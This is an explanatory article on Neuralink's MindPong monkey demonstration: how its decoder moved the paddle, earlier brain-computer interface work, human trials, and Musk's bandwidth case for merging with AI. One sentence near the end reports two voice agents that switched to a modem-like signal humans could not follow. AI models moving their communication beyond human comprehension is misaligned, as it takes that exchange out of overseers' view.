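# Neuralink's MindPong monkey demonstration and the case for merging humans with AI

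## What the video showed and how the implant moved the paddle

Neuralink, an American company co-founded by Elon Musk in 2016, makes brain implants for controlling computers. On 8 April 2021 it posted a three-minute YouTube video of a monkey playing Pong, the Atari bat-and-ball game, without a joystick. Neuralink had put an implant in each side of the brain of the monkey, a nine-year-old male macaque named Pager, about six weeks earlier. The video's narrator remarks that the fur on his head has not quite grown back (Science Friday, *How Novel Is Neuralink?*, 2021). Pager drank banana smoothie through a straw as a reward while he played. Musk tweeted that the animal was playing "telepathically using a brain chip!!" Kahn and Vanian (2022) report in *Inside Neuralink, Elon Musk's mysterious brain chip startup* that the video had been viewed 5.7 million times by January 2022.

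A monkey's video game comes up in debates about AI because Musk wants the implant to help people merge with machines. He has long held that they must do so to keep up with AI, as Medical Xpress' *Hands-free* (2021) noted in its story on the video. To judge that idea by the video, readers need to know what signals left Pager's head and what the computer did with them.

### Spikes, electrodes and the Link

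A brain–computer interface (BCI) measures brain activity and turns it into commands for a computer or machine. The relevant activity here is the spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron produces when it fires. An electrode is a contact that picks up voltage from nearby neurons, and engineers often call it a channel.

Regalado, in *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse*, equates Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes with about a thousand neurons. This is a fair but loose shorthand, because an electrode can sit near several active neurons or near none. *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019), Neuralink's white paper on an earlier, wired version of the device, reports that 43.4% of the channels on one array in a rat recorded spikes, and that many spikes appeared on several neighbouring channels at once. The best array recorded spikes on 70%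 of its channels. These figures come from rats and older hardware, so they do not carry over to Pager, but they are a reason not to treat electrode counts as neuron counts.

Neuralink calls its implant the Link, or N1. In 2021 it was a sealed disk about as wide as a US quarter, which sat in a hole in the skull, under the scalp. According to Kahn and Vanian, 64 threads hung from the disk, each much thinner than a human hair and carrying 16 electrodes, for a total of 1,024. The threads bend, so they can move with the brain as it shifts and pulses. They are too fine for a surgeon to place by hand, so a robot inserts them. The disk holds a Bluetooth radio, a battery that recharges wirelessly and the chips that process the signals. Pager had two implants, with 2,048 electrodes in total.

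Neuralink placed the electrodes in the hand and arm areas of the monkey's motor cortex, which helps plan and carry out voluntary movement. Each side of the motor cortex controls the opposite side of the body. Many neurons there have directional tuning, meaning they fire more for movement in one direction than in others. One neuron might fire fastest when the hand moves up, another when it moves down or to the left.

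The demonstration depends on this directional tuning. Neuralink's blog post *Pager Plays MindPong* plots activity during a game from the 100 channels most strongly tuned to upward movement and the 100 most strongly tuned to downward movement. The first group became more active as the paddle rose, and the second as it fell. By comparing the two groups, a computer can make a rough guess at which way Pager wants to move the paddle.

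### Three stages with the joystick

The short version of the story, in which a monkey plays Pong with his mind, runs together three situations that are different as evidence.

The video begins with Pager using an ordinary joystick to move a cursor to squares that lit up on a grid. Each success earned him smoothie, according to Gizmodo. While his hand controlled the cursor, the two Links recorded activity in his motor cortex. This stage showed that the implants could record during a task, and it supplied the next stage with brain activity matched, moment by moment, to known hand movements.

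Neuralink then unplugged the joystick, and the cursor followed the output of the decoder, the software model that turns spike counts into an intended movement. Pager kept moving the disconnected joystick, so the implant was still recording the brain activity of a monkey making real arm movements.

Pager played Pong only in the last stage, after Neuralink had removed the joystick. He controlled the paddle on the right of the screen, and the narrator explains that he "simply thinks about moving his hand up or down." That is an inference, since nobody can ask Pager what he is thinking. Removing the joystick also does not guarantee that his arm stayed still. Years earlier, researchers at Duke University had taken two monkeys through the same three stages with a hand-held pole. *Cortical Modulations Increase in Early Sessions with Brain-Machine Interface* (Zacksenhouse, Lebedev and colleagues,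 2007) reports that recordings from the wrist muscles and biceps showed no activity once the pole was gone. Neuralink's post includes no such recordings.

The missing joystick shows that signals from Pager's brain moved the paddle, because no other controller was left. Whether the same thing would work for someone who cannot move at all is harder to judge, and it would help to know what Pager's arm was doing. The post also gives no score or error rate. The narrator calls Pager "amazingly good" at the game, and Tom's Guide's *Neuralink video shows monkey mind-controlling Pong* says the technology even seemed to improve his play, but Neuralink published nothing that would let a reader check either remark.

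### From voltage to paddle

Neuralink describes the processing in enough detail to follow it from the electrode to the screen.

The Link amplifies the tiny voltage at each of its 1,024 electrodes and digitises it, recording it as a number many thousands of times a second. This produces far more data than its radio can send. In a public challenge to engineers to compress such recordings, Neuralink put the N1's raw output at about 200 megabits per second (1,024 electrodes, 20,000 samples a second, 10 bits a sample) and its radio's capacity at about 1 megabit per second.

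Algorithms on the chip pick out the spikes on each electrode and discard the rest, so the implant does not send the voltages themselves. A strict detection threshold keeps out noise but also loses real spikes. In the white paper on the earlier device, Musk reports that a permissive setting, which let through a false spike about once every five seconds, worked better than a strict one, but he does not show the data. He also reports that the company did not usually sort spikes by the neuron they came from. Sorting takes effort, and BCI decoders work almost as well without it.

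Every 25 milliseconds, the Link sends 1,024 numbers over Bluetooth to a computer, one for each electrode. Each number is the count of spikes on that electrode since the last message. Most of these counts will be small, because 25 milliseconds is short even on the timescale of neural firing.

The computer then regroups the counts over several windows of time, from the latest 25 milliseconds to the past 250. Neurons differ in when they fire relative to a movement, and a single short window would miss some of these differences. The longer windows also smooth out random variation, since a neuron may fire twice in one 25-millisecond slice and not at all in the next even when the intended movement hasn't changed.

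Next comes the decoder proper. Neuralink says only that it computes a "weighted sum" of the current and recent counts. Written out in the usual form for a decoder of this kind, that is:

velocity = baseline + (weight₁ × count₁) + (weight₂ × count₂) + …

with one term for every electrode and window. A weight expresses how strongly, and in which direction, spikes on that electrode push the paddle. An electrode near up-tuned neurons gets a positive weight and one near down-tuned neurons a negative weight. Electrodes whose activity has nothing to do with vertical movement get a weight close to zero and drop out of the sum.

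The baseline is a constant that corrects for neurons firing even when the animal wants no movement. Neuralink does not mention one in its post, but published decoders commonly include one. The linear decoder in *Neuronal Activity Distributed in Multiple Cortical Areas during Voluntary Control*, another monkey experiment, scales the firing rate and then subtracts a fixed amount, so that a low rate gives a negative velocity and a high rate gives a positive one.

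In the last step, the software turns velocity into position. Every 25 milliseconds, it multiplies the new velocity by the time elapsed and adds the result to the paddle's previous position.

An invented example with only two electrodes shows the arithmetic. Take the baseline as zero and consider a single 25-millisecond window.

| Electrode | Weight (cm/s per spike) | Spikes in 25 ms | Contribution |
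|---|---|---|---|
| Up-tuned | +2 | 3 | +6 cm/s |
| Down-tuned | −2 | 1 | −2 cm/s |
| Sum | | | +4 cm/s |

The paddle's velocity is 4 centimetres per second upward, so in 0.025 seconds it moves 0.1 centimetres, a step too small to notice. If the counts stay the same for a full second, forty of these steps move the paddle 4 centimetres. If each electrode records one spike in the next window, the contributions cancel and the paddle stops.

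The baseline keeps the paddle still when the monkey is at rest. In the same example, suppose the up-tuned electrode usually records two spikes at rest and the down-tuned electrode records one. The sum is then +2 cm/s, so the paddle would drift upward without a baseline. Adding a baseline of −2 cm/s cancels the drift.

It also shows why more electrodes help. With two, one stray spike changes the velocity by 2 cm/s, half the total in the table. With a couple of hundred well-tuned channels, each needs only a small weight, and stray spikes on different channels tend to offset one another.

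Pager completes the system by watching the paddle. When he sees it overshoot, his motor cortex responds, and a corrected velocity follows within a fraction of a second. Engineers call this a closed loop. Joseph O'Doherty, who led Neuralink's brain signals team and co-wrote the Duke study, said in an IEEE Spectrum interview, *An inside engineering look at the brain implant company’s near and far* (2021), that really high performance takes attention to the loop as well as a good recording device. The Link carried signals only from the brain to the computer, so Pager had to follow the ball on the screen. Neuralink had designed the chip in its 2019 device so that it could also stimulate the brain through every channel, but the white paper did not demonstrate this, and nothing in the MindPong post involves it.

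### How much data, and how much control

One Link sends 40 messages a second with 1,024 counts each, or 40,960 counts per second. At eight bits per count, which is more than such small numbers need, that is about a third of a megabit per second, within the radio's limit. Pager's second Link doubles the number of counts.

Pong needs only one quantity from the decoder, the paddle's vertical velocity, while the cursor task needs two because a cursor also moves sideways. The decoder updates the velocity forty times a second, but a player decides much less often whether to move the paddle up, move it down, or hold it still until the ball comes back.

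Bandwidth is how much data an interface can carry per second, whether or not the user intends any of it. The information rate is how many bits per second of deliberate choice the user conveys. The Link's bandwidth was high for the field, since Neuralink says earlier systems had at most a few hundred electrodes. Neuralink gave no information rate for Pager, and Pong would have been a poor test because it gives the player so few choices.

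The word "telepathically" is also misleading, because the decoder had weights only for hand movement. The system could not have detected Pager's other thoughts, such as whether he liked the smoothie.

### Calibration without a working arm

Calibration sets the weights, and it requires recordings made while the intended movement is known. For Pager, the joystick provided this information. For each slice of time, the software had a set of spike counts and the joystick movement that went with them, and it fitted a mathematical model relating the two. *Elon Musk's Neuralink shows monkey with brain-chip playing videogame by thinking* (Chang, 2021) quotes the narrator's explanation of this step. An electrode that recorded many spikes whenever the stick went up received a positive weight. According to Medical Xpress, a few minutes of play were enough for calibration.

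This method fails for people with paralysis, whom Neuralink wants to help first. They cannot push a joystick, so there are no hand movements to pair with the spikes.

The replacement relies on a finding by BrainGate, a group of American researchers who have run implant trials in paralysed people since the 2000s. Neurons in the motor cortex remain tuned to the direction of intended movement even when the body can no longer carry it out. So the researchers show the person a cursor that moves to targets by itself, and ask them to imagine guiding it with a mouse or a finger on a trackpad. The software treats the cursor's direction at each moment as the direction the person intends. It can then fit the weights as before, using the imagined movement in place of the real one. If the person's attention wanders, the assumed direction is wrong, but with enough repetitions the software can still find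 the pattern.

There is good evidence that this works. Regalado writes that Dennis DeGray, a BrainGate participant paralysed from the neck down, begins each day's session by imagining simple movements, such as drawing a circle, which the software uses to adjust itself to his neurons. *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* reports that a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, gained control of a cursor after only 40 seconds of calibration. *Independent Mobility Achieved through a Wireless Brain-Machine Interface* describes two macaques that drove a robotic platform they were sitting on, and reports that the decoder could be trained without any joystick movements.

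In the macaque study, some neurons behaved very differently under joystick control and under brain control. Decoder weights fitted while a monkey is moving its arm may therefore work less well when the arm is still. The Duke monkeys did lose accuracy at first, both when the decoder took over and when they stopped moving their arms, though they improved with practice. Neuralink did not say in its post whether Pager's accuracy dropped in a similar way.

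### What Neuralink said the implant was for

Neuralink's stated purpose in the post is medical. Its "first goal" is to give people with paralysis their "digital freedom" back, meaning the ability to text, browse the web, make photographs and art, and play video games. It then hopes to treat other neurological disorders and disabilities. One possibility it mentions is to read movement signals from the brain and use them to stimulate nerves and muscles, so that a paralysed person could move their own limbs again.

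Earlier implants had connectors that passed through the skin, and a technician or caregiver had to plug the user in. Neuralink wanted a device that people could operate by themselves and take anywhere. It also wanted more electrodes, for more reliable control, and surgery automated enough to serve "millions of patients". Three months later, O'Doherty told IEEE Spectrum that the team was working on keyboard and mouse control for people with paralysis, aiming for the typing rate of an able-bodied person, and hoping to beat the world record for information rate from a BCI.

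The post does not mention AI. Musk's tweets that week were also about medical uses. CNN's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink claims monkeys can play Pong using just their minds* reported his claims that the first product would let a paralysed person use a smartphone faster than someone using their thumbs, and that later versions might help paraplegics to walk. The case for merging humans with AI comes from other statements. In July 2020 Musk tweeted "If you can't beat em, join em" and called it the company's mission statement. Regalado quotes Neuralink's eventual goal as a "whole brain interface" that would connect biological and artificial intelligence more closely.

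## What was new in the demonstration, and what human patients have done since

Monkeys had been moving computer cursors with their brains for about twenty years when Pager played Pong, and a paralysed man had already played Pong the same way. Most of the neuroscientists interviewed about the video were therefore unsurprised by the game and more interested in the hardware.

### Earlier experiments

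The field is usually said to have begun in 1969, when the American physiologist Eberhard Fetz placed an electrode beside a single neuron in a monkey's motor cortex and connected it to the needle of a meter. The monkey got a food pellet when the neuron fired fast enough to push the needle past a mark. After training, the monkeys could raise the firing rate of a newly chosen neuron by 50 to 500 per cent. Fetz had no decoder, and each monkey learned by trial and error how to move the needle.

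By 2002 researchers could skip most of that training. Mijail Serruya, John Donoghue and colleagues at Brown University fitted a decoder to 7 to 30 neurons in the motor cortex. *Instant neural control of a movement signal* (2002) reports that a monkey could immediately use it to move a cursor to any new position on its part of the screen. The university's announcement, *Researchers demonstrate direct, real-time brain control of cursor* (2002), describes a procedure very close to Neuralink's. Three rhesus monkeys first moved the cursor with a mouse-like handle while the team recorded their neurons. Then, in the middle of a simple pinball video game, the researchers disconnected the handle and let the decoder control the cursor, for an average of about two minutes at a time. The monkeys kept moving their hands as if nothing had changed. Thin cables ran from the electrodes to the computer.

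A year later José Carmena, Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues at Duke University added a robot arm. Their two monkeys had many more electrodes, up to 320 in one animal, spread over several brain areas. The monkeys learned to reach and grip with the robot arm, eventually without moving their own arms. They saw a cursor that moved with the robot arm's position and changed size with its grip force.

Human trials followed soon after. The clinical review *Brain-computer interface* dates the first implant of BrainGate's 96-electrode array in a paralysed patient to 2004, in a pilot trial of four people. Leigh Hochberg, Donoghue and colleagues published the first patient's results in 2006. He was Matthew Nagle, a 25-year-old whose spinal cord had been severed by a knife three years earlier. With the implant, he opened simulated email, worked a television, opened and closed an artificial hand, and played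 Pong.

In 2008 Andrew Schwartz and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh had monkeys feed themselves with a robot arm while their own arms were restrained. The monkeys controlled four independent quantities, or degrees of freedom, three for moving the arm through space and one for working its gripper, compared with one for a Pong paddle.

### What Neuralink added

Paul Nuyujukian, who directs a brain-interface laboratory at Stanford University, told Science Friday that the Link recorded from about 1,000 channels, while research implants in people recorded from about 100. He also considered the sealed, wireless design an advance. The difference in channels, which he called an "order of magnitude", is between one Link and one standard array. Nathan Copeland, a man with a spinal injury who appeared on the same programme, had four arrays with a total of 256 channels, so Pager's two Links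 had eight times as many.

Monkeys had controlled machines wirelessly before the video. In 2016, the macaques that drove the robotic platform did so by radio, and the Duke laboratory's monkeys did much the same with a motorised wheelchair. Both groups wore the transmitter on the head. Sealed implants had also been used in animals. In 2013, David Borton, Arto Nurmikko and colleagues at Brown described a rechargeable 100-channel device that sent recordings from under the skin of pigs and monkeys for more than a year. People had also received Synchron's Stentrode, which has only 16 electrodes, sits in a blood vessel beside the motor cortex and connects to a unit under the skin of the chest.

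Neuralink was the first to have an animal control something in real time using a fully implanted device with about a thousand channels that pick up individual spikes. That was a considerable achievement, though narrower than being the first to show "wireless brain control."

### The neuroscientists' verdicts

Schwartz was the least impressed. Cameron, in *Neuralink monkey video merely shows “rudimentary” demo, says BCI pioneer*, quotes him calling the performance "very rudimentary" and saying that researchers had shown such control more than twenty years before. He liked the recording equipment but thought Neuralink should be able to do more with it. He said his own group had achieved far more with one or two hundred electrodes, so a team with 2,000 should manage at least ten degrees of freedom. He also said Neuralink should be able to get its monkey moving in three dimensions "like tomorrow".

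This is a fair criticism of the video but a weaker one of the device. A company making a short YouTube film will pick a game everybody recognises, and Pager's implants were only six weeks old. But Serruya's monkeys had already steered a cursor in two dimensions with at most 30 neurons. Pong needs only one dimension, so it could not show whether the extra electrodes helped.

Andrew Jackson, a professor of neural interfaces at Newcastle University, thought the control looked impressive but could not say how it compared with the best existing work until Neuralink published its data. Wakefield's *Elon Musk's Neuralink 'shows monkey playing Pong with mind'* reports that he saw the lack of cables through the skin as the advance. Bacteria can get in where a wire passes through, so a closed implant should be safer for patients and kinder to laboratory animals. Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech professor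 who works on brain interfaces, told Futurism that the demonstration was exciting and the wireless implant a significant improvement, though paralysed people had already shown similar control with wired devices.

Nuyujukian agreed with them about the control and rated the hardware highly. He also vouched for the integrity of the people who built it, though he described them as friends and colleagues and so was not a fully independent judge. He was cautious about how much the evidence showed. To get permission for a human trial, Neuralink would have to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the implant was safe, effective and reliable in several monkeys, and it had publicly demonstrated the implant in only one.

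Copeland had used implants for six years. In the games he played, he could control a couple of dimensions of movement and perhaps a button or two. With ten times as many neurons, he expected to play more complex games, and he wanted to play them wirelessly on any device. He said he would take a Neuralink implant, but only once his own had stopped working, because nobody yet knew how long such arrays last in a person.

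Press coverage of Pager revived Musk's well-known answer to academic critics, which came from an earlier argument. In August 2020, after Neuralink showed pigs with implants, Jackson called the work "solid engineering but mediocre neuroscience". According to Futurism, Musk replied on Twitter that many academics "overweight the value of ideas" and give too little credit for making them work. The two were closer on the hardware than the exchange suggests, since Jackson had praised the engineering. Musk's reply does not address Jackson's request for data, which came the following year.

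### What viewers could not check

The video runs for three minutes, and Pager must have played for much longer. Without a count of trials, a viewer cannot tell whether those minutes were typical or the best of several weeks. It is also hard to know how much skill the rallies required without an error rate. If the paddle covered a fifth of its side of the screen and the ball arrived at random heights, a paddle that never moved would still return about one ball in five, so a hit rate is informative only when compared with that baseline. Daily scores would also have shown whether control held steady as the implants aged.

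Without a published method, it is unclear whether software helped Pager steer. In Schwartz's feeding experiment, the computer corrected the monkeys' movements during training and gave less help as they improved. Neuralink mentions no such help for Pager, and nothing in the video suggests it, but a video would not necessarily show it.

Nagle had controlled a cursor years after his injury, so the lack of recordings from Pager's arm muscles weakens the medical case less than it might seem to. But it limits what anyone can conclude about how well Neuralink's own decoder would work in patients, because Pager was healthy and his arm may still have been moving.

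### Neuralink's animals

Katy Taylor of Cruelty Free International called the experiment in the video "grotesque". Neuralink answered that vets oversaw its animals' care and that Pager shared a treehouse with his companion, Code. In February 2022 the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, an American group that campaigns against animal experiments, complained to the US Department of Agriculture that Neuralink's monkeys at the University of California, Davis had suffered infections and other harm from their implants between 2017 and 2020. Neuralink denied mistreating them, but acknowledged that vets had put down six monkeys for medical reasons, including four suspected infections linked to the device and one surgical complication. That December Reuters reported a federal investigation, and complaints from employees that hurried work was killing more animals than necessary. In July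 2023 the department told Congress it had found no breaches of animal-welfare law apart from a 2019 incident that the company had itself reported. FDA inspectors found lapses in record-keeping and quality control at Neuralink's animal laboratory that year. The department's findings clear the company of most of the legal charge, but they don't settle whether fewer animals could have died, because American law sets standards for care and leaves the number of animals largely to the laboratory.

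### The first patients

Musk had tweeted that human trials might begin in 2021, but the first operation took place on 28 January 2024, at the Barrow Neurological Institute in Phoenix. An accident at a lake in 2016 had left the patient, Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down, and he had been using a stick held in his mouth to operate a screen. In *The Merge*, Vance writes that Arbaugh hoped to use the implant for activities including browsing the web, texting, shopping and playing video games. Vance also writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but the surgery gave him control of a cursor, which he demonstrated that March by playing chess online.

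The 2024 review *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration* notes that Neuralink announced shortly after the operation that some of the implant's threads had retracted. Fewer electrodes now picked up usable signals, and Arbaugh's control got worse. The Wall Street Journal put the loss at about 85 per cent of the threads. Neuralink left the implant in place and made the software more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons. In May 2024, the company said Arbaugh's performance had passed its original level.

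If 15 per cent of the threads remained, Arbaugh regained good control of a cursor with roughly 150 electrodes, not many more than Nagle had in 2004. This fits Schwartz's view that a thousand channels should allow much more than that. The threads' retraction also shows why six weeks with one monkey, Pager, was weak evidence that the implant would last.

When surgeons operated on the second patient, Alex, in the summer of 2024, they reduced the brain's movement and left a smaller gap between the implant and the brain's surface. Neuralink reported no thread retraction this time. Alex used design software and played video games, and later became the first person to control an assistive robotic arm with the device. In June 2026, according to Neuralink, surgeons began pushing the threads through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, without cutting it open.

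The number of recipients has grown quickly. The Debrief's *Neuralink's First Human Trials Mark One Year of Control Through Telepathy* (2025) reported three participants and more than 4,900 hours of use by February 2025. Seven British patients had surgery between October and December that year, according to the London hospital group UCLH (2026). NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* describes the first of them, a man with motor neurone disease who began moving a cursor the day after his operation and went home the same day. Neuralink reported 21 participants in January 2026 and "30+" on 25 November.

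Neuralink gave that latest figure when it announced FDA permission for a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to seek approval to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the permission is to run a study and that the implant remains experimental. The company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last.

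Outside scientists still have little to examine. In October 2025 PYMNTS (2025) reported, citing Bloomberg, that Neuralink had sent the New England Journal of Medicine a paper on its first three patients. The Debrief's *Neuralink Submits First Human Clinical Data for Peer Review* adds that the paper covers safety outcomes. More than a year later, the company's list of publications did not include it. The list does include a preprint on motor cortex, a workshop summary about trial design and a conference abstract of early speech results. Some thirty people have now received the implant, and Jackson's 2021 request is still mostly unanswered.

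### From cursors to speech

Neuralink's newest trial, VOICE, moves from hand movements to speech. Its participants cannot communicate because of ALS, stroke or spinal injury. The implant picks up brain activity related to the words they want to produce, and software turns it into text and a synthetic voice. The Chinese technology site IT之家 covered the company's announcement in *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). It reported that one participant with ALS reached 75 words a minute in the first week, with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and errors in 5.8 per cent of words. The site notes that Neuralink did not describe the test or say whether the performance lasted. Neuralink plans to enrol about six people in the trial, which mainly measures safety over twelve months, with speech as a secondary outcome. The deadline for reporting results is October 2029, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT07224256*.

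University researchers have published much more. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, from the BrainGate trial, follows a man with ALS who received four 64-electrode arrays in 2023. Before that, he communicated at 6.8 words a minute through expert interpreters. The team's first paper on him, in 2024, reported 97.5 per cent accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary at about 32 words a minute, so Neuralink's participant was more than twice as fast but somewhat less accurate. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the man used the system for 3,800 hours over two years without researchers present, and that he works full time. In November 2026 the Davis group described a trained singer with ALS who had regained enough control of pitch to sing a scale, according to The Straits Times' *Brain implants give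 ALS patients the voice to speak and sing* (2026). Outside experts told the newspaper that the field still needs fully implantable systems, which Neuralink already has.

In October 2026 Neuralink connected speech decoding to an AI model. Its engineers spent 72 hours building prototypes of new features at the home of Kenneth, a VOICE participant who has had ALS for seven years. One prototype let him imagine saying "Hey Neuralink" and a task, which an agent running on Grok, the AI model from another of Musk's companies, would then carry out on his computer. In the demonstration it opened YouTube. Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, describes two more prototypes. One detects when the user is trying to speak, so he doesn't have to press a button to start and stop. The other feeds the decoded speech directly into a phone call, and Kenneth used it to call his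 wife.

新智元's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), an excitable Chinese account, says Musk has connected Grok to the human brain, but its own explanation is more modest. A person steering a cursor may need dozens of small movements to finish a task and has to watch the screen throughout. With an AI agent, the person gives one sentence and the software works out the steps, so each command achieves more without more electrodes.

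The saving could be large for someone who cannot speak or type, but it comes from Grok's ability to use a computer, so anyone who can type the same sentence gets it too. The implant produced the sentence. Grok received the decoded request much as it would from a keyboard, and Kenneth saw the result on a screen. As with Pager, Neuralink showed the feature working in one subject and did not say how often it failed.

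## Whether a faster link to the brain would let people keep up with AI

Kenneth could set Grok to work with one sentence, but Musk worries that people produce such sentences far too slowly. He says that even benign AI will outpace people because they cannot get information out of their heads fast enough. His argument for merging humans with AI is that an implant would speed up this communication, so people could stay involved in whatever AI goes on to do.

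### Musk's statements

In February 2017 Musk told the World Government Summit in Dubai that he expected a "closer merger" of biological and digital intelligence. Fortune (2017) quotes him as saying it was "mostly about bandwidth", and "particularly output". According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk says humans need to merge with machines or risk becoming*, he said computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and a person typing on a phone at about 10. At Neuralink's launch event in July 2019 he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, and that a high-bandwidth implant would let them "go along for the ride".

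He gave a fuller account on the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024 (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He estimated that a person averages less than one bit per second over a day, because nobody communicates 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day's 86,400 seconds. He said an AI used to terabits per second would get bored, because talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree". He thought implants might reach 100 or 1,000 bits per second in the coming years and perhaps a megabit per second in five years. Eventually, he said, people's output might grow a thousandfold, a millionfold or more.

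Musk also predicted that within a year or two someone with an implant would outperform a professional gamer because of a faster reaction time (Fortune, 2024). Skipping the nerves and muscles of the arm might shorten the delay before each move by a fraction of a second, without letting the player convey any more information per second.

Musk's comparison in Dubai overstates the gap, because his trillion bits per second for a computer is a bandwidth, while his ten for a person is an information rate. A fairer comparison would count the information in the words an AI writes. At about five bits a word, a common estimate for English, a chatbot that writes 100 words a second conveys 500 bits per second. That is fifty times Musk's figure for a person, rather than the hundred billion times his comparison implies.

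Fifty is still a lot, and machines needn't use English with each other. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice agents each confirmed that the other was an AI, then switched to a modem-like sound that no human listener could follow. So Musk has good grounds for saying that AI communicates faster than people do, but it is much more doubtful that an implant would help.

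### How fast the implants are

Engineers usually measure a cursor BCI with a grid of squares. One square lights up, and the user must select it. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* describes a 36-square version for monkeys, in which the monkey selects a square by holding the cursor on it for 450 milliseconds. The monkey can select any square at any time, so selecting the right one conveys information, as pressing a key on a keyboard does.

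The usual formula is:

information rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

N is the number of squares. The formula subtracts one from N because a real keyboard would need a delete key. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, since the user would need another selection to delete it. With 900 squares, someone who makes 52 correct selections and 3 wrong ones in a minute has a net 49. The logarithm of 899 to base 2 is about 9.8, so the rate is 9.8 × 49 ÷ 60, or about 8 bits per second.

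The same 49 selections on a grid of 36 would give 4.2 bits per second, though bigger squares are easier to hit. Grid size therefore matters when comparing scores. The man with ALS in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* averaged 1.67 bits per second on a grid of 36 and 2.90 on a grid of 196, though the researchers had also adjusted the cursor's speed control by then.

| User | Bits per second |
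|---|---|
| Three BrainGate participants, 2017 | 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 |
| Man with ALS, electrodes in speech motor cortex | 2.9 |
| Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink | 9.5 |
| "Nick", Neuralink | over 10 |
| Able-bodied people with a mouse | 8 to 10 |

The 2017 figures come from *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface*. Two of those participants had scored 0.93 and 0.64 in an earlier study. Arbaugh's score comes from ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, which says Neuralink's test, Webgrid, has 900 squares and the best score at the company is 17.1, on a slightly finer grid. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the range for a mouse and says several Neuralink participants have exceeded it. One of them, Nick, did so in his first week.

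In the Fridman transcript, Musk credits Arbaugh with "a bit per second", which he calls twice the world record. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* says it is unclear which record he meant, since the 2017 volunteers had all done better than one bit per second. He probably said "eight bits per second" and the transcriber misheard him.

Neuralink has given some people with paralysis roughly the cursor control of an able-bodied person with a mouse. This is a large improvement on 2017, but reaching a megabit per second would take another 100,000-fold increase. Arbaugh's score also casts some doubt on the idea that more electrodes bring proportionally more output, because he came close to the rates of the best later participants even with most of his threads retracted. The comparison is only suggestive, since the participants are different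 people using different versions of the software.

### Faster than thumbs?

In 2021 Musk promised that Neuralink's users would be able to use a smartphone faster than other people can with their thumbs. That promise is easiest to check for texting. In 2019 Kseniia Palin and colleagues timed 37,000 volunteers typing on their phones and found an average of 36 words a minute.

Controlling a cursor would not by itself let people keep up with AI. At 8 bits per second on an on-screen keyboard with 30 keys, a user would select about 99 characters, or 20 words, a minute, assuming the rate stayed the same with larger keys.

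Decoding attempted finger movements is faster. In March 2026 BrainGate described a system in which participants try to press the keys of an imagined keyboard and a language model corrects the output. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports that one participant reached 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute with 1.6 per cent of words wrong. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences. BrainGate's earlier system, which decoded imagined handwriting, reached 90 characters a minute, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

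Smithsonian Magazine says that 22 words a minute is as fast as an able-bodied smartphone user can text. That is about right for older people but well short of Palin's average. BrainGate's 2021 handwriting paper used 115 characters a minute as the typical speed for people of its participant's age, 65.

Tesla North reports that a Neuralink implant has allowed typing at 40 words a minute, just above that average, and the VOICE participant's 75 words a minute is about double it. So about five years after Musk made his promise, it has roughly come true for text, for the fastest users the company has described. Nobody seems to have timed other phone tasks, such as scrolling and switching between apps.

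### The case that thought is slow

Musk's promise about thumbs only required implants to match ordinary hands, but his argument about AI requires them to be much faster. Zheng and Meister, two neuroscientists at Caltech, think this is impossible. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), they estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second, whatever part of the body they use.

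Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

One bit per character is plausible, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is so predictable that a reader who has seen the start of a sentence can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on this predictability, and their speed drops sharply when they have to type random characters. The calculation leaves out how hard the typist hits each key because that doesn't affect the text.

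At five bits a word, a person would have to speak or type about 17,000 words a day to average one bit per second. Musk's estimate for a whole day is therefore about right for most people, even though he treats a token as a single bit.

Slow fingers might be what limits a typist's speed. To test this, Zheng and Meister look for tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so studying one means taking in about 65 bits. A recent record holder studied the cube in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, while hardly needing to move. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and professional players of the video game StarCraft act at about 10 bits per second.

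The figure of ten bits per second is only approximate. Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech at 39, though they get only 13 for English speech when they use the method they used for typing. A range of 5 to 50 would be more accurate. The difference hardly affects the dispute with Musk, who hopes for thousands or millions.

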